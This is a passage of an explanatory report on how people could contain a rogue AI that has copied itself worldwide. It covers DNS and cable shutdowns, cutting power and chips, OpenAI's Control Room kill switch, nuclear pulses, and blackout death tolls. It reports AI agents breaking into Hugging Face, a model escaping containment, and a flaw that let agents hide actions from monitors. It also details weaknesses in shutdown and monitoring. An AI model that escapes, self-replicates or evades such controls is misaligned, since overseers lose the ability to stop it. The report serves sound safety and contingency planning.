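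Each letter also stands for many machines. Make Tech Easier gives a total of 2,003 worldwide on 11 August 2026, which helps explain why Netnod denies that most root servers are in the United States, even though most of the operators are American. To shut down its letter, an operator would have to reach all its machines quickly from some central point, and any it missed would keep answering queries. According to the Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026), the operators use varied software and equipment and hundreds of network providers so that no single failure stops them all. This variety protects the system against faults and attackers, but it would not prevent the operators from agreeing to switch the system off.

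A shutdown of the root would take effect slowly, because resolvers store and reuse the answers they receive. Fewer than 1 per cent of lookups typically need a new answer from the root. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day, while the operators' *FAQ* says that root answers can last up to two days. Security checks may explain part of the difference, since Rothenberger and colleagues found that some of the records these checks use expired after 24 hours.

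Even a day is slow compared with the copying speeds Palisade measured. If each copy of an AI tried to copy itself every 50 minutes and succeeded a third of the time, one copy could become about 4,000 in 24 hours, provided they didn't run out of machines.

Some resolvers would keep working for longer because network administrators often keep their own copy of the root's data. Anyone can download the complete file from seven of the 13 root server letters. Hospitals and banks could do this to prepare for a shutdown, but an AI could do the same.

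On 23 December 2025, attackers flooded ten of the 13 root server letters with more than a terabit of traffic per second for just under ten minutes, according to Root Server Operators' *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026). The operators know of no errors that users could see, only minor delays to some lookups. This shows that the system can cope with a short disruption, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if all 13 letters stopped for days, because cached answers last far longer than ten minutes and the attack didn't stop all ten letters from answering.

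Vermeer mainly doubts that losing DNS would hinder a capable AI at all, since DNS "is a solution to a human problem". People remember names, and most of the software they use looks names up, so they would lose web pages, email and many payment systems as cached answers expired. But routers deliver data by numerical address. A program can keep using addresses it has saved, or try addresses at random, as the Conficker worm did in Egypt. Resolvers themselves have to start from numerical addresses, and according to IANA's *Root Name Servers*, much resolver software comes with a list of the root servers' addresses built in.

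Losing DNS would still disrupt some AI systems. Large online services change their IP addresses, so a saved list of them would go out of date. An agent that relies on a company's hosted model would also stop working if the company's own systems failed without DNS.

### Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables

Stopping BGP or DNS would leave the wires in place, and an AI that could work around the loss might keep using them. Cutting the physical connections would be more reliable, but there are many of them. Counts of active internet exchange points range from just over 1,000 to more than 1,500. According to Vermeer, there were more than 600 active or planned undersea cables in early 2025. Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, counts 607 in service and 102 planned. These cables reportedly carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents.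 TeleGeography's *2026 Submarine Cable Map* (2026) shows 1,893 landing stations, where cables come ashore.

To shut down the whole internet, thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites, and nearly every country would have to agree. Vermeer considers this physically impossible in any useful time. In NYU Tandon's *What would it take to shut down the entire internet?*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos compares the task to closing every road in the world.

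A partial shutdown is more realistic than a full one because a few sites carry a disproportionate share of the traffic. The biggest exchange points include those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, and each tends to keep its equipment in a few buildings. In 2016, an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, where Ashburn is, though that share may have changed since. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic.

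The United States could not do even that alone, because only one of those five exchange points, Ashburn's, is in the country. TeleGeography told Congress that 96 of the 596 cables then in service landed in the United States, so disconnecting those 96 would leave about five-sixths of the world's cables running.

Much of the disrupted traffic would also take other routes. Large content companies have private links that bypass the public exchange points, and some have private undersea cables that do the same. Satellites and connections within each country would remain. Vermeer concludes that even losing every exchange point in the world would probably slow internet traffic without halting it.

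How people disconnect a cable also affects how quickly they can reconnect it. Technicians can switch the equipment in a landing station back on, but if someone cuts a cable at sea, a repair ship's crew has to bring the ends aboard and splice in a new section, fusing each glass fibre individually.

### What a slow connection could still carry

Copies of an AI can't coordinate without a connection, but even a very slow one lets them exchange instructions almost at once, because text takes up so little space. Sending weights takes much longer. The largest model in Palisade's copying test had 119 gigabytes (952 gigabits) of weights, which would take 95 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second and just over 26 hours at 10 megabits per second.

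| Speed of the link | Small model, 15 GB | Palisade's largest, 119 GB | Very large model, 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 12 seconds | 95 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 minutes | 16 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 20 minutes | 2 hours 39 minutes | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 3 hours 20 minutes | 26 hours | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 33 hours | 11 days | 93 days |

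These times are for an AI that has the whole link to itself. After a partial shutdown, it would compete with everyone else for the remaining capacity, so its transfers would probably take longer.

Slower transfers could give people a lot more time. An AI that tries to copy itself every 50 minutes and succeeds a third of the time would reach 1,000 copies in about 20 hours if it had enough machines. If each attempt involved sending 119 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second, each would take about 27 hours, and reaching 1,000 copies would take almost four weeks.

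But an AI would only have to send its weights to another continent once, even if that took a day over a slow link. It could then spread from there at full speed, because connections inside a data centre or a city can stay fast while the undersea cables are down. If the model was one that anyone can download, the weights might already be on a machine nearby. Losing capacity would therefore delay an AI most while it was still in one region, and much less once it had spread as widely as Vermeer assumes.

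A 99 per cent loss of capacity could be almost as bad for people as a complete shutdown, because hospitals, banks and millions of households would have to share what was left. Network companies could reserve some of it for essential services, but an AI already running on a hospital's computers would benefit from that reserved capacity too.

### What the United States could do alone

At best, any of these methods would contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove its copies without using the internet. Vermeer suggests that other AI programs could help. One type would spread between machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, while another would find and remove the AI's copies. Vermeer considers such programs more likely to work than an internet shutdown or HEMP, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, but calls them highly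 speculative. A program strong enough to defeat a rogue AI might also be hard to control. Vermeer suggests releasing these programs before shutting down the internet, which makes sense because they would need a working network to spread.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore of the highest importance. The exploratory analysis lists what would have to be true for each method to work but doesn't estimate how likely that is. Nobody has tried any of these shutdowns on a global scale.

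The conclusion applies only to what the United States could do alone and at short notice. Much of the difficulty with Tier 1 networks and exchange points arises because Washington has no authority over foreign companies. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could order its own providers to disconnect, as Egypt and Iran did. Vermeer accepts that advance coordination could allow other options, including rapid local and national responses. Private links, satellites, and any country that refused to take part would still be problems.

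Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres, because they lack global reach, but describes them as probably critical to any overall strategy. Vermeer thinks that if people know where the AI is running, cutting power to those data centres or the surrounding region would probably be better than using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

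## Cutting power and computing hardware

The narrowest way to deny an AI its processors is for the company running it to stop its own machines. OpenAI did this several times between July and October 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped its most advanced models from doing research in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold after that.

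Staff then reviewed each piece of stopped work to decide what could safely restart. OpenAI says the new security measures brought great cost and delays. It estimates that monitoring alone uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

On 20 September, a research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's DNS filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

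### A 35-second switch

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), each job needs permission whenever it asks a model for more output. When a job should stop, the monitoring software sends the job's identity to Control Room, and the servers refuse its next request. The delay occurs because servers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it works again, so an AI couldn't keep itself running by disabling it.

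The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring software triggers the halt. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, an alert could take 30 minutes, and staff had another 30 to rule out a false alarm. The software also has to detect the activity. Reuters reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

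Control Room works because the jobs have to request output from OpenAI's servers, which a replica with its own weights never has to do. To reach that replica, the switch would have to be in the chip, as in the design Mark Nitzberg described. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a similar proposal in 2024. According to Axios, the think tank thinks existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to bypass, and countries would have to agree to put it in all cutting-edge AI chips.

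### Who owns the chips

Without such a switch, responders would have to ask or force the chips' owners to turn them off. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so their cloud providers could also shut it down.

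The rest of the computing hardware is harder to trace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a "significant minority" of compute to owners outside its main groups of large technology companies, AI developers and Chinese customers. Its estimates leave out chips smuggled into China.

Responders can't work out where chips are just from who owns them, because American companies often build data centres abroad. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues surveyed AI supercomputers in 2025 and found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but the survey covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Data on individual sites are also incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's fleet had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Companies are now building single sites of a gigawatt or more, so two of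 them could hold as much computing power as OpenAI used worldwide at that time.

Stopping the leading developers would probably leave most of the world's AI chips running. Epoch AI measures AI chips in equivalents of the H100, the data-centre chip that Palisade used. Its median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI in December 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch also thinks the top developers probably have less than half of all AI compute, which would put the world total above 12 million.

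### How much hardware a copy needs

The table gives rough requirements for one copy of each model size discussed earlier. The diesel figures are for a generator that burns a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, but small generators burn more.

| Model | Hardware for one copy | Power | Diesel per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion numbers, compressed (15 GB) | One high-end gaming card | 0.5 kilowatts | 3 litres |
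| Palisade's largest (119 GB) | 2 H100s | 2 kilowatts | 12 litres |
| One trillion numbers (1 TB) | 16 H100s, in two servers | 20 kilowatts | 120 litres |

If the world has 12 million H100-equivalents and responders switch off 99 per cent of them, the remaining 120,000 could still hold about 7,500 copies of the trillion-number model. That is an upper limit, since the AI would have to find and break into those machines. The number of copies also depends on memory, whereas H100-equivalents measure speed. Still, cutting capacity from 750,000 copies to 7,500 would greatly reduce, though not eliminate, the work the AI could do.

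Keeping small models off hardware is much harder. Steam, an online store for computer games, has more than 130 million monthly users. If one in a hundred owns a graphics card that can run a 30-billion-parameter model, there are over a million suitable machines, nearly all in private homes. Nobody could collect or switch off that many in an emergency without cutting power to whole cities.

The weights of many capable models are already public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models had trailed the best private ones by about four months. A developer's halt system cannot control a downloaded model. But the strongest downloadable models still need data-centre chips.

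### Disconnecting a data centre from the grid

The grid operator can cut a data centre's power if the owner refuses to shut it down or an AI has taken over the owner's controls. At a large site with its own substation, the operator's control room would first ask the site to reduce its demand, then lower output at power stations to match and open the substation's circuit breakers. A crew could lock the breakers open so that nobody could close them remotely.

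Grid operators would have to plan the order of disconnections before cutting off many large sites. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup supplies almost simultaneously. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and voltages rose. Operators brought the voltage down without a wider failure, but they hadn't planned for a drop that large. Disconnecting several gigawatt-scale sites in the same minute would cause a much larger drop.

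Texas has gone further than most places in preparing to cut off large electricity users. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, covers sites that need at least 75 megawatts. Those connecting after 31 December 2025 must have the arrangements and any equipment needed for their utility to cut their supply when the grid is short of power. In an emergency, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, can also have large sites with enough backup generation reduce their demand or switch to their own generators.

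The law left much of the detail to Texas's utility commission and ERCOT, which have been writing rules since. Some of ERCOT's draft rules would do the opposite of a shutdown and require data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips, to avoid sudden drops in demand like the one in Virginia.

The Texas law deals with power shortages, so a data centre that switches to its own generators has done what the grid needs. But its servers keep running, so the switch wouldn't help contain an AI. The remote controls could also become a target. Gruetzemacher recommends manually operated physical controls for shutting down energy infrastructure, which would be harder for an AI to block.

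### Batteries, diesel and gas

Once a data centre has switched from batteries to diesel generators, it can run for as long as it has fuel. Many sites store enough for one or two days and have contracts for more. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running entirely on diesel would burn about six million litres a day, or roughly 170 tanker loads. Few suppliers could keep delivering that much during a blackout, but two servers holding one large model would need only 120 litres a day.

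Some new AI sites also have gas-fired generators. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, has a gas plant of about 360 megawatts. The plant can run for as long as the underground pipeline that supplies it keeps its pressure. A wide blackout may eventually lower that pressure, because some of the compressors that push gas along pipelines run on electricity. To stop the site sooner, responders would have to close its gas valve as well as open its breakers.

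Some of the largest AI sites have less backup power than smaller data centers. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Fairwater site in Atlanta has no on-site generators or conventional battery backup for its AI chips, because the local grid is so reliable. Opening the breakers there would stop most of the chips at once. Sites that host hospitals' and banks' systems usually have more backup, because their customers pay for it. If grid power were cut, an AI on rented chips at one of those sites could keep running longer than an AI at a much larger training site.

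Sending people to a data centre would be more reliable than cutting its power from outside. Many data centres have an emergency switch that disconnects a whole computer room, including its batteries. Staff can also turn off the generators or remove the chips. These methods leave the neighbours' power on, but they only work if responders know which building to go to and can get in.

If responders don't know where the AI is running, they might consider cutting power to a whole region or country. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by severity, with denying compute in the middle class and shutting down power in the most severe. People would accept the catastrophic harm caused by the most severe class only to prevent an existential outcome.

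### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their grid power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in an accident that shows which systems stop first when the power fails. The grid's voltage had been swinging that morning, and just after 12:32 it began to climb. Power stations disconnected to prevent damage. Many had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more stations disconnected. Spain lost its main links with France within seconds. The blackout covered the whole peninsula and caused deaths.

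Data-centre operators in Portugal and Spain reported that their sites had switched to generators and stayed in service, but many people quickly lost their internet connections. Cloudflare measured an immediate fall in traffic of about half in Portugal and 60 per cent in Spain. Within five hours, as the batteries in phone masts ran down, traffic was about 90 per cent below normal in Portugal and 80 per cent below in Spain.

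An AI in one of those data centres could have kept running while most of the people looking for it lost phone and internet access. The outage was too short to show what would have happened once the diesel ran out. A copy on a home computer would have stopped immediately unless the house had its own battery or generator. A blackout could therefore stop many small copies that responders couldn't find individually, at least until the power came back.

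### Restarting a grid

A grid can't simply come back on after a total shutdown, because most power stations need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans and control systems normally draw it from the grid. Engineers call restarting without outside help a black start, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Operators check for damage and open breakers across the network, dividing it into sections they can power up separately.
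2. A few stations start by themselves. These are often hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with a diesel generator or battery to get them going.
3. Operators send that power along a chosen line to a larger station, so that it can start its own equipment.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks. Too much demand can stall the generators and too little can push the voltage too high. Demand is also hard to predict, because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all start at once.
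5. When several areas are running, operators match their voltage and timing and join them together. Connecting two areas out of step could damage equipment or black them out again.
6. They add the remaining power stations and customers until the whole grid is back.

Great Britain requires its grid operator to be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. Real recoveries have often been faster, though most had help from a neighbouring grid.

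| Blackout | Time to restore power | What affected the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2003 | About 18 hours, with Sicily last | Links to neighbouring countries |
| South Australia, 2016 | 80 to 90% of the demand that could be restored within 8 hours | A link to Victoria; black-start generators failed to work as planned |
| Venezuela, 2019 | Nearly a week in much of the country | Restart attempts failed |
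| Portugal, 2025 | About 12 hours | Two black-start stations, then links to Spain |
| Spain, 2025 | About 15 and a half hours | Links to France and Morocco |

Spain was receiving power from France 11 minutes after the collapse and from Morocco about 20 minutes later. Portugal's black-start stations needed several attempts, and the country got no power from Spain until about six hours after the collapse. If the countries around Spain had shut down their own grids to contain the same AI, both restarts would have taken longer.

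A planned shutdown could be easier to reverse than an accidental blackout. Operators could leave equipment undamaged, put crews in position and perhaps keep some power stations running just enough to supply themselves. But they would have to keep the grid off while people looked for copies of the AI. In an accidental blackout, operators start restoring power at once, while the substation batteries are charged and the black-start stations have full fuel tanks. Several days into a planned shutdown, many of the batteries would be flat, and crews would have to bring generators to operate some breakers.

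Restarting also depends on telecommunications. Controllers need data from substations to see voltages and operate breakers, and they need to speak to power-station staff at each step. Grid companies have private networks with backup power, but repair crews and fuel suppliers also use public phones. Telecoms sites in turn need power from the grid. If the links fail, people have to drive to substations, operate the switches by hand and find some way to report what they have done.

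In December 2015, hackers remotely opened breakers in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it by hand within about six hours, while the rest of the national grid was still running. Doing the same across a whole country without phones would take far more people. A government that cut networks and electricity together would therefore have to leave the grid's own communication links running and make sure the AI wasn't using them.

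### A nuclear pulse

Vermeer considers a high-altitude nuclear explosion because its electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could in theory disable power and computers anywhere in the world without other countries' cooperation. The explosion produces a very fast pulse that creates high voltages in wires. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, this pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could be enough to destroy small electronic parts connected to it. The explosion also produces a slower pulse that can damage long power lines and the equipment attached to them.

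Buildings weaken the fast pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would cut its strength to a tenth, and concrete or brick would block less but still a significant amount. Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. The damage from a real pulse is very hard to predict, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting one off.

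The grid is more exposed than data centres because its longer wires pick up more energy. HEMP could wreck the public supply and leave many data centres running on on-site generators, as they did during the blackout in Spain and Portugal, but for far longer. A black start requires working equipment, and replacing large transformers can take years because manufacturers have long waiting lists even in normal times.

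One explosion wouldn't cover much ground at close to full strength, either. For the pulse to reach peak strength on the ground, the weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse can then reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds 75 per cent of its peak over only about 100,000. The contiguous United States covers about eight million square kilometres, so covering it at that strength would take around 80 explosions, and Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and it isn't known how long that takes.

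Aiming only at data centres would take fewer weapons, but a government that knew which centres to hit could often ask their owners or the local grid operator to disconnect them. HEMP would have an advantage mainly in countries that refused, where it would be most likely to start a war. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and Vermeer warns that even partner nations might respond in kind unless Washington had convincingly explained its intentions beforehand.

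Even without retaliation, HEMP would help only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or backups could recover while people still lacked the power, computers and communications they needed to respond. Vermeer calls HEMP highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

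## Deaths and illness when power and communications fail

No government has cut off a whole country's electricity to contain an AI, so the evidence on how many people would die comes from accidents and storms. Few deaths caused by a blackout are recorded that way. If someone's heart fails in a cold, dark flat, the death certificate usually gives heart disease as the cause. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths by subtracting the number of people who would normally have died in that place and season from the number who did. This estimate includes deaths that nobody connected with the blackout, but it can't show which deaths those were, and it is less reliable when the effect is small compared with ordinary daily variation.

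### Spain and Portugal, about ten hours

The blackout of 28 April 2025 lasted about ten hours and came in mild weather. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout, allowing for temperature, public holidays and covid. It estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95 per cent range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the 167. Portugal had no clear increase.

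Over the full week, Spain's estimated excess deaths fell to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days, or ordinary variation over the week may have hidden a small real effect.

García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's own monitoring system and reached a similar estimate, but interpreted it more cautiously. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* puts the three-day excess at 147 deaths, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. They compared it with the same weeks in other years and found 11 higher three-day totals among the 162 days they checked, so an excess of this size can happen without a blackout. The power cut also interrupted the reporting of deaths for a few days, so a government running a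 deliberate shutdown might not know how many people it was killing until afterwards.

### New York, about a day

New York City lost power at about 4:10 p.m. on 14 August 2003, when temperatures were above 32°C, and did not fully regain it until the following evening. Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the pattern from 1987 to 2005, adjusting for weather and season. Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent (range 28 to 287) and deaths from disease by 25 per cent (12 to 41), or about 90 extra deaths altogether. The risk of dying stayed slightly raised for the rest of the month, which suggests that the blackout did not only hasten deaths that were about to happen.

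The New York estimate is about 11 deaths per million residents, compared with roughly 4 per million in Spain. New York's blackout lasted longer and happened in hotter weather, in a city of tall buildings, which may explain the higher rate. But the ranges are wide enough that some of the difference could be chance.

### Texas, two days on average

In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid. More than two-thirds of Texans lost power, for 42 hours on average and up to five days in some places. The state's final count was 246 deaths (Svitek, 2022). Of these, 161 people died of cold, 25 of existing illnesses made worse by things like interrupted dialysis or oxygen, 22 on icy roads and 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning. Fires and falls killed the rest (Insurance Journal, 2022).

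Excess-death estimates are about three times as high as the state's count. BuzzFeed News (2021) predicted weekly deaths from the 2015 to 2019 pattern and excluded deaths recorded as covid. It found 702 more deaths than expected in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. The economist Ariel Karlinsky later estimated 814 excess deaths, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). The state health department replied that it had counted deaths, while Karlinsky's figure was a statistical exercise.

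The count depended on somebody noticing the connection. Only about a dozen of the state's 254 counties have a medical examiner's office. In the rest, elected officials who need no medical training certify the cause of death. BuzzFeed News describes an 89-year-old woman in Galveston County whose oxygen supply was off for about 18 hours. Her death was recorded as heart failure until a reporter told the medical examiner about the power cut. Heart disease deaths across Texas jumped by more than 200 that week, so the official figure probably missed many cases like hers and is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

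### Puerto Rico, weeks to months

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and destroyed much of the grid. The average household went about 84 days without electricity and, according to a Harvard study, about 41 days without mobile phone service. The government's death count stayed at 64 for months because it included only deaths that a death certificate or other document linked to the hurricane.

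Researchers working from death records soon produced much higher estimates. *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* estimated 1,085 deaths from figures up to October, and Medical Xpress' *Death toll from Hurricane Maria estimated to be larger than previously thought* (2018) reported an estimate of up to 1,139.

The best-known estimate of the death toll, 4,645, came from a survey instead. In *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore, Marqués and their colleagues asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had died, and compared the death rate with the official one for late 2016. Their sample contained only 38 deaths after the storm, so the estimate ranges from 793 to 8,498. The survey is more useful on causes. Families attributed a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted health care.

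The government then commissioned George Washington University to determine the death toll. Carlos Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (2018), estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018, with a range of 2,658 to 3,290. They accounted for the many people who had left the island, because a smaller population should have fewer deaths. The authorities adopted the estimate of 2,975.

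Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 18,510 deaths from mid-September 2017 to March 2018, only 1,650 more than a year earlier. Adjusting for population loss, by applying the earlier year's death rate to their smaller population figure, raises the excess to about 2,200. That population figure is a two-year average and probably still includes people who had left, which would make the true excess higher. An estimate near 3,000 therefore looks sound, and the 4,645 looks like a noisy measurement of the same excess.

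### How people die

In New York, 7.6 per cent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Prezant, Clair and colleagues' *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout* reports a surge of emergency calls and hospital visits during the blackout from people whose breathing devices had stopped. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. That is probably too high, because even if New York's share applied in every country, about 600 million people would live in such households.

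Most of the people who die seem to be older and chronically ill, and medical equipment losing power is only one of the dangers they face. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, which covers older and disabled Americans insured by Medicare in 2018, links even one-hour outages to more admissions for heart and lung disease. Counties where more people used medical equipment at home had lower admission rates after outages. The researchers had expected the opposite, but people with such equipment may prepare better. In New York, 70 per cent of households with it had basic supplies for a power cut, compared with 56 per cent of other households.

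Cold was the leading cause of death in the Texas count, and it strains the heart as well as causing hypothermia. People also die trying to keep warm. Generators, barbecues and cars give off carbon monoxide, which has no smell and builds up indoors. Doctors in Texas treated more than 1,400 people for carbon monoxide poisoning, according to *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States* (Hanchey, Jiva and colleagues, 2023). When an ice storm cut power in Toronto in 2013, emergency departments there diagnosed 98 cases, compared with one in Ottawa, which kept its power, according to *Assessing health impacts of the December 2013 Ice storm in Ontario, Canada*. *US Emergency Department Use and Operations Amid Natural Disasters* reports that emergency visits for carbon monoxide rose from 11 to 202 in Kentucky's 2009 ice storm. The danger isn't limited to winter, since carbon monoxide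 and fires account for half of the eight official deaths from the spring blackout in Spain and Portugal.

Water supplies fail soon after the power does. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* notes that the 2003 blackout stopped the pumps that supply buildings of more than six floors, and the lifts residents would have used to fetch water. Sewage works also lost power that day and released untreated sewage into the city's rivers and harbour. In Texas, about 590 public water systems had trouble, and 12 million people had to boil their water, many of them without a working stove. In Puerto Rico, the risk of dying from sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection, rose by 43 per cent, the largest increase of any cause in Cowan and colleagues' study. Poor hygiene and untreated wounds may partly explain this rise.

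Outages also stop medical treatment. Dialysis patients usually need treatment every two or three days on a machine that requires power and clean water. When Texan clinics closed, their patients called ambulances to take them to hospitals that were already short of water and slow to admit anyone. Ambulances waiting outside could not respond to other calls. Houston would normally have borrowed crews from other Texan cities, but those cities had the same problems. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and having to climb stairs among the likely reasons for New York's extra deaths in 2003.

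### How many of these deaths the outage caused

Storms kill people whether or not the power fails. Karlinsky attributes most of the Texan deaths to the outage because neighbouring states had the bad weather too, but kept their power and saw no spike in deaths. This is good evidence, although a rise is harder to detect in those states because they have far fewer people. The comparison shows only that losing power in a hard frost is deadly, and the same outage in April would have killed fewer people.

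Nursing homes allow a closer comparison because the same storm can cut power to some and not others. After Hurricane Irma struck Florida in 2017, residents of homes that lost power were about 25 per cent more likely to die within a week, and 10 per cent more likely within a month, than residents of homes that kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. Homes that lost power may also have had more wind damage, so the outage may not explain the whole difference.

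*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) covered 45,439 residents in Texas, and compared the change in death rates at 231 homes that lost power or water with the change at 943 that lost neither. The weekly death rate, usually about half a per cent, was higher by 0.13 percentage points (0.03 to 0.23) in homes that lost either, and by 0.60 points in homes that lost both. Homes that lost only power showed no significant increase. The study left out the week of the storm and the week after, so it measures only delayed deaths. Even so, it suggests that a home with gas heating, running water and a generator can get through a short outage, and that failures are worse in combination.

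By contrast, *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* concluded that the outages around Tokyo after a typhoon in 2019 had little effect on mortality themselves. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite the study for an 11 per cent rise in deaths in the three days after the typhoon cut power.

Unlike a blackout caused by a hurricane, a planned shutdown would not come with storm damage. People could have some warning, and fewer of them would freeze or overheat in mild weather. But a government facing a spreading AI might not be able to wait for mild weather, and it would probably be cutting communications at the same time.

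### When only communications fail

On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus stopped emergency calls in several states and territories for about 14 hours. Ordinary calls still worked. An Australian phone that loses its own network can place an emergency call through another company's, but these phones still had an Optus signal, so they did not switch. Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus, counted 455 failed calls. Early reports linked four deaths to the failure. South Australian police thought one of them, a baby's, was probably unrelated, because his grandmother had got through straight away on another phone.

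An ambulance might not have saved the other three people, and there's no reliable way to estimate deaths from the number of failed calls. In June 2023, a fault at BT, which handles Britain's 999 calls, caused almost 14,000 call attempts to fail over ten and a half hours. Ofcom, the regulator, found no confirmed cases of serious harm. Many callers could try again or use another number, as the baby's grandmother did, but a national shutdown that included phones would remove both options.

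The evidence from deliberate shutdowns is mostly testimony. When India cut phones and internet in Kashmir in August 2019, heart specialists lost the WhatsApp group they used to read scans for doctors in small hospitals. A urologist in Srinagar told reporters that patients were missing chemotherapy because nobody could order the drugs, and police detained him. In February 2024, when most of Sudan lost its communications during the civil war, volunteer kitchens in Khartoum had to stop serving meals because their donations arrived through a banking app. These accounts make it very likely that long shutdowns kill people. Nobody appears to have estimated how many, which would be hard because governments tend to shut down networks during crackdowns and wars that are killing people anyway.

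Hospitals can keep treating emergencies after losing their own networks, as Ireland's did in 2021, but the Irish hospitals still had working phones and nearby hospitals to send patients to.

### Blackouts of several weeks

There are only scenarios for a long blackout in a rich country. The most thorough is *What Happens During a Blackout* (2011), from the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment. It uses expert reports and past outages to examine how an outage of at least two weeks across several German states would affect each service.

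In the office's scenario, most phones stop working immediately or within days, and petrol stations can't pump fuel. Hospitals run a reduced service on generators, while dialysis centres and care homes begin to close. Shops empty within days and can't easily restock. Insulin and blood products run short. The office expected medical care in the affected area to collapse by the end of the first week, even with help from nearby regions. It gave no estimate of the number of deaths.

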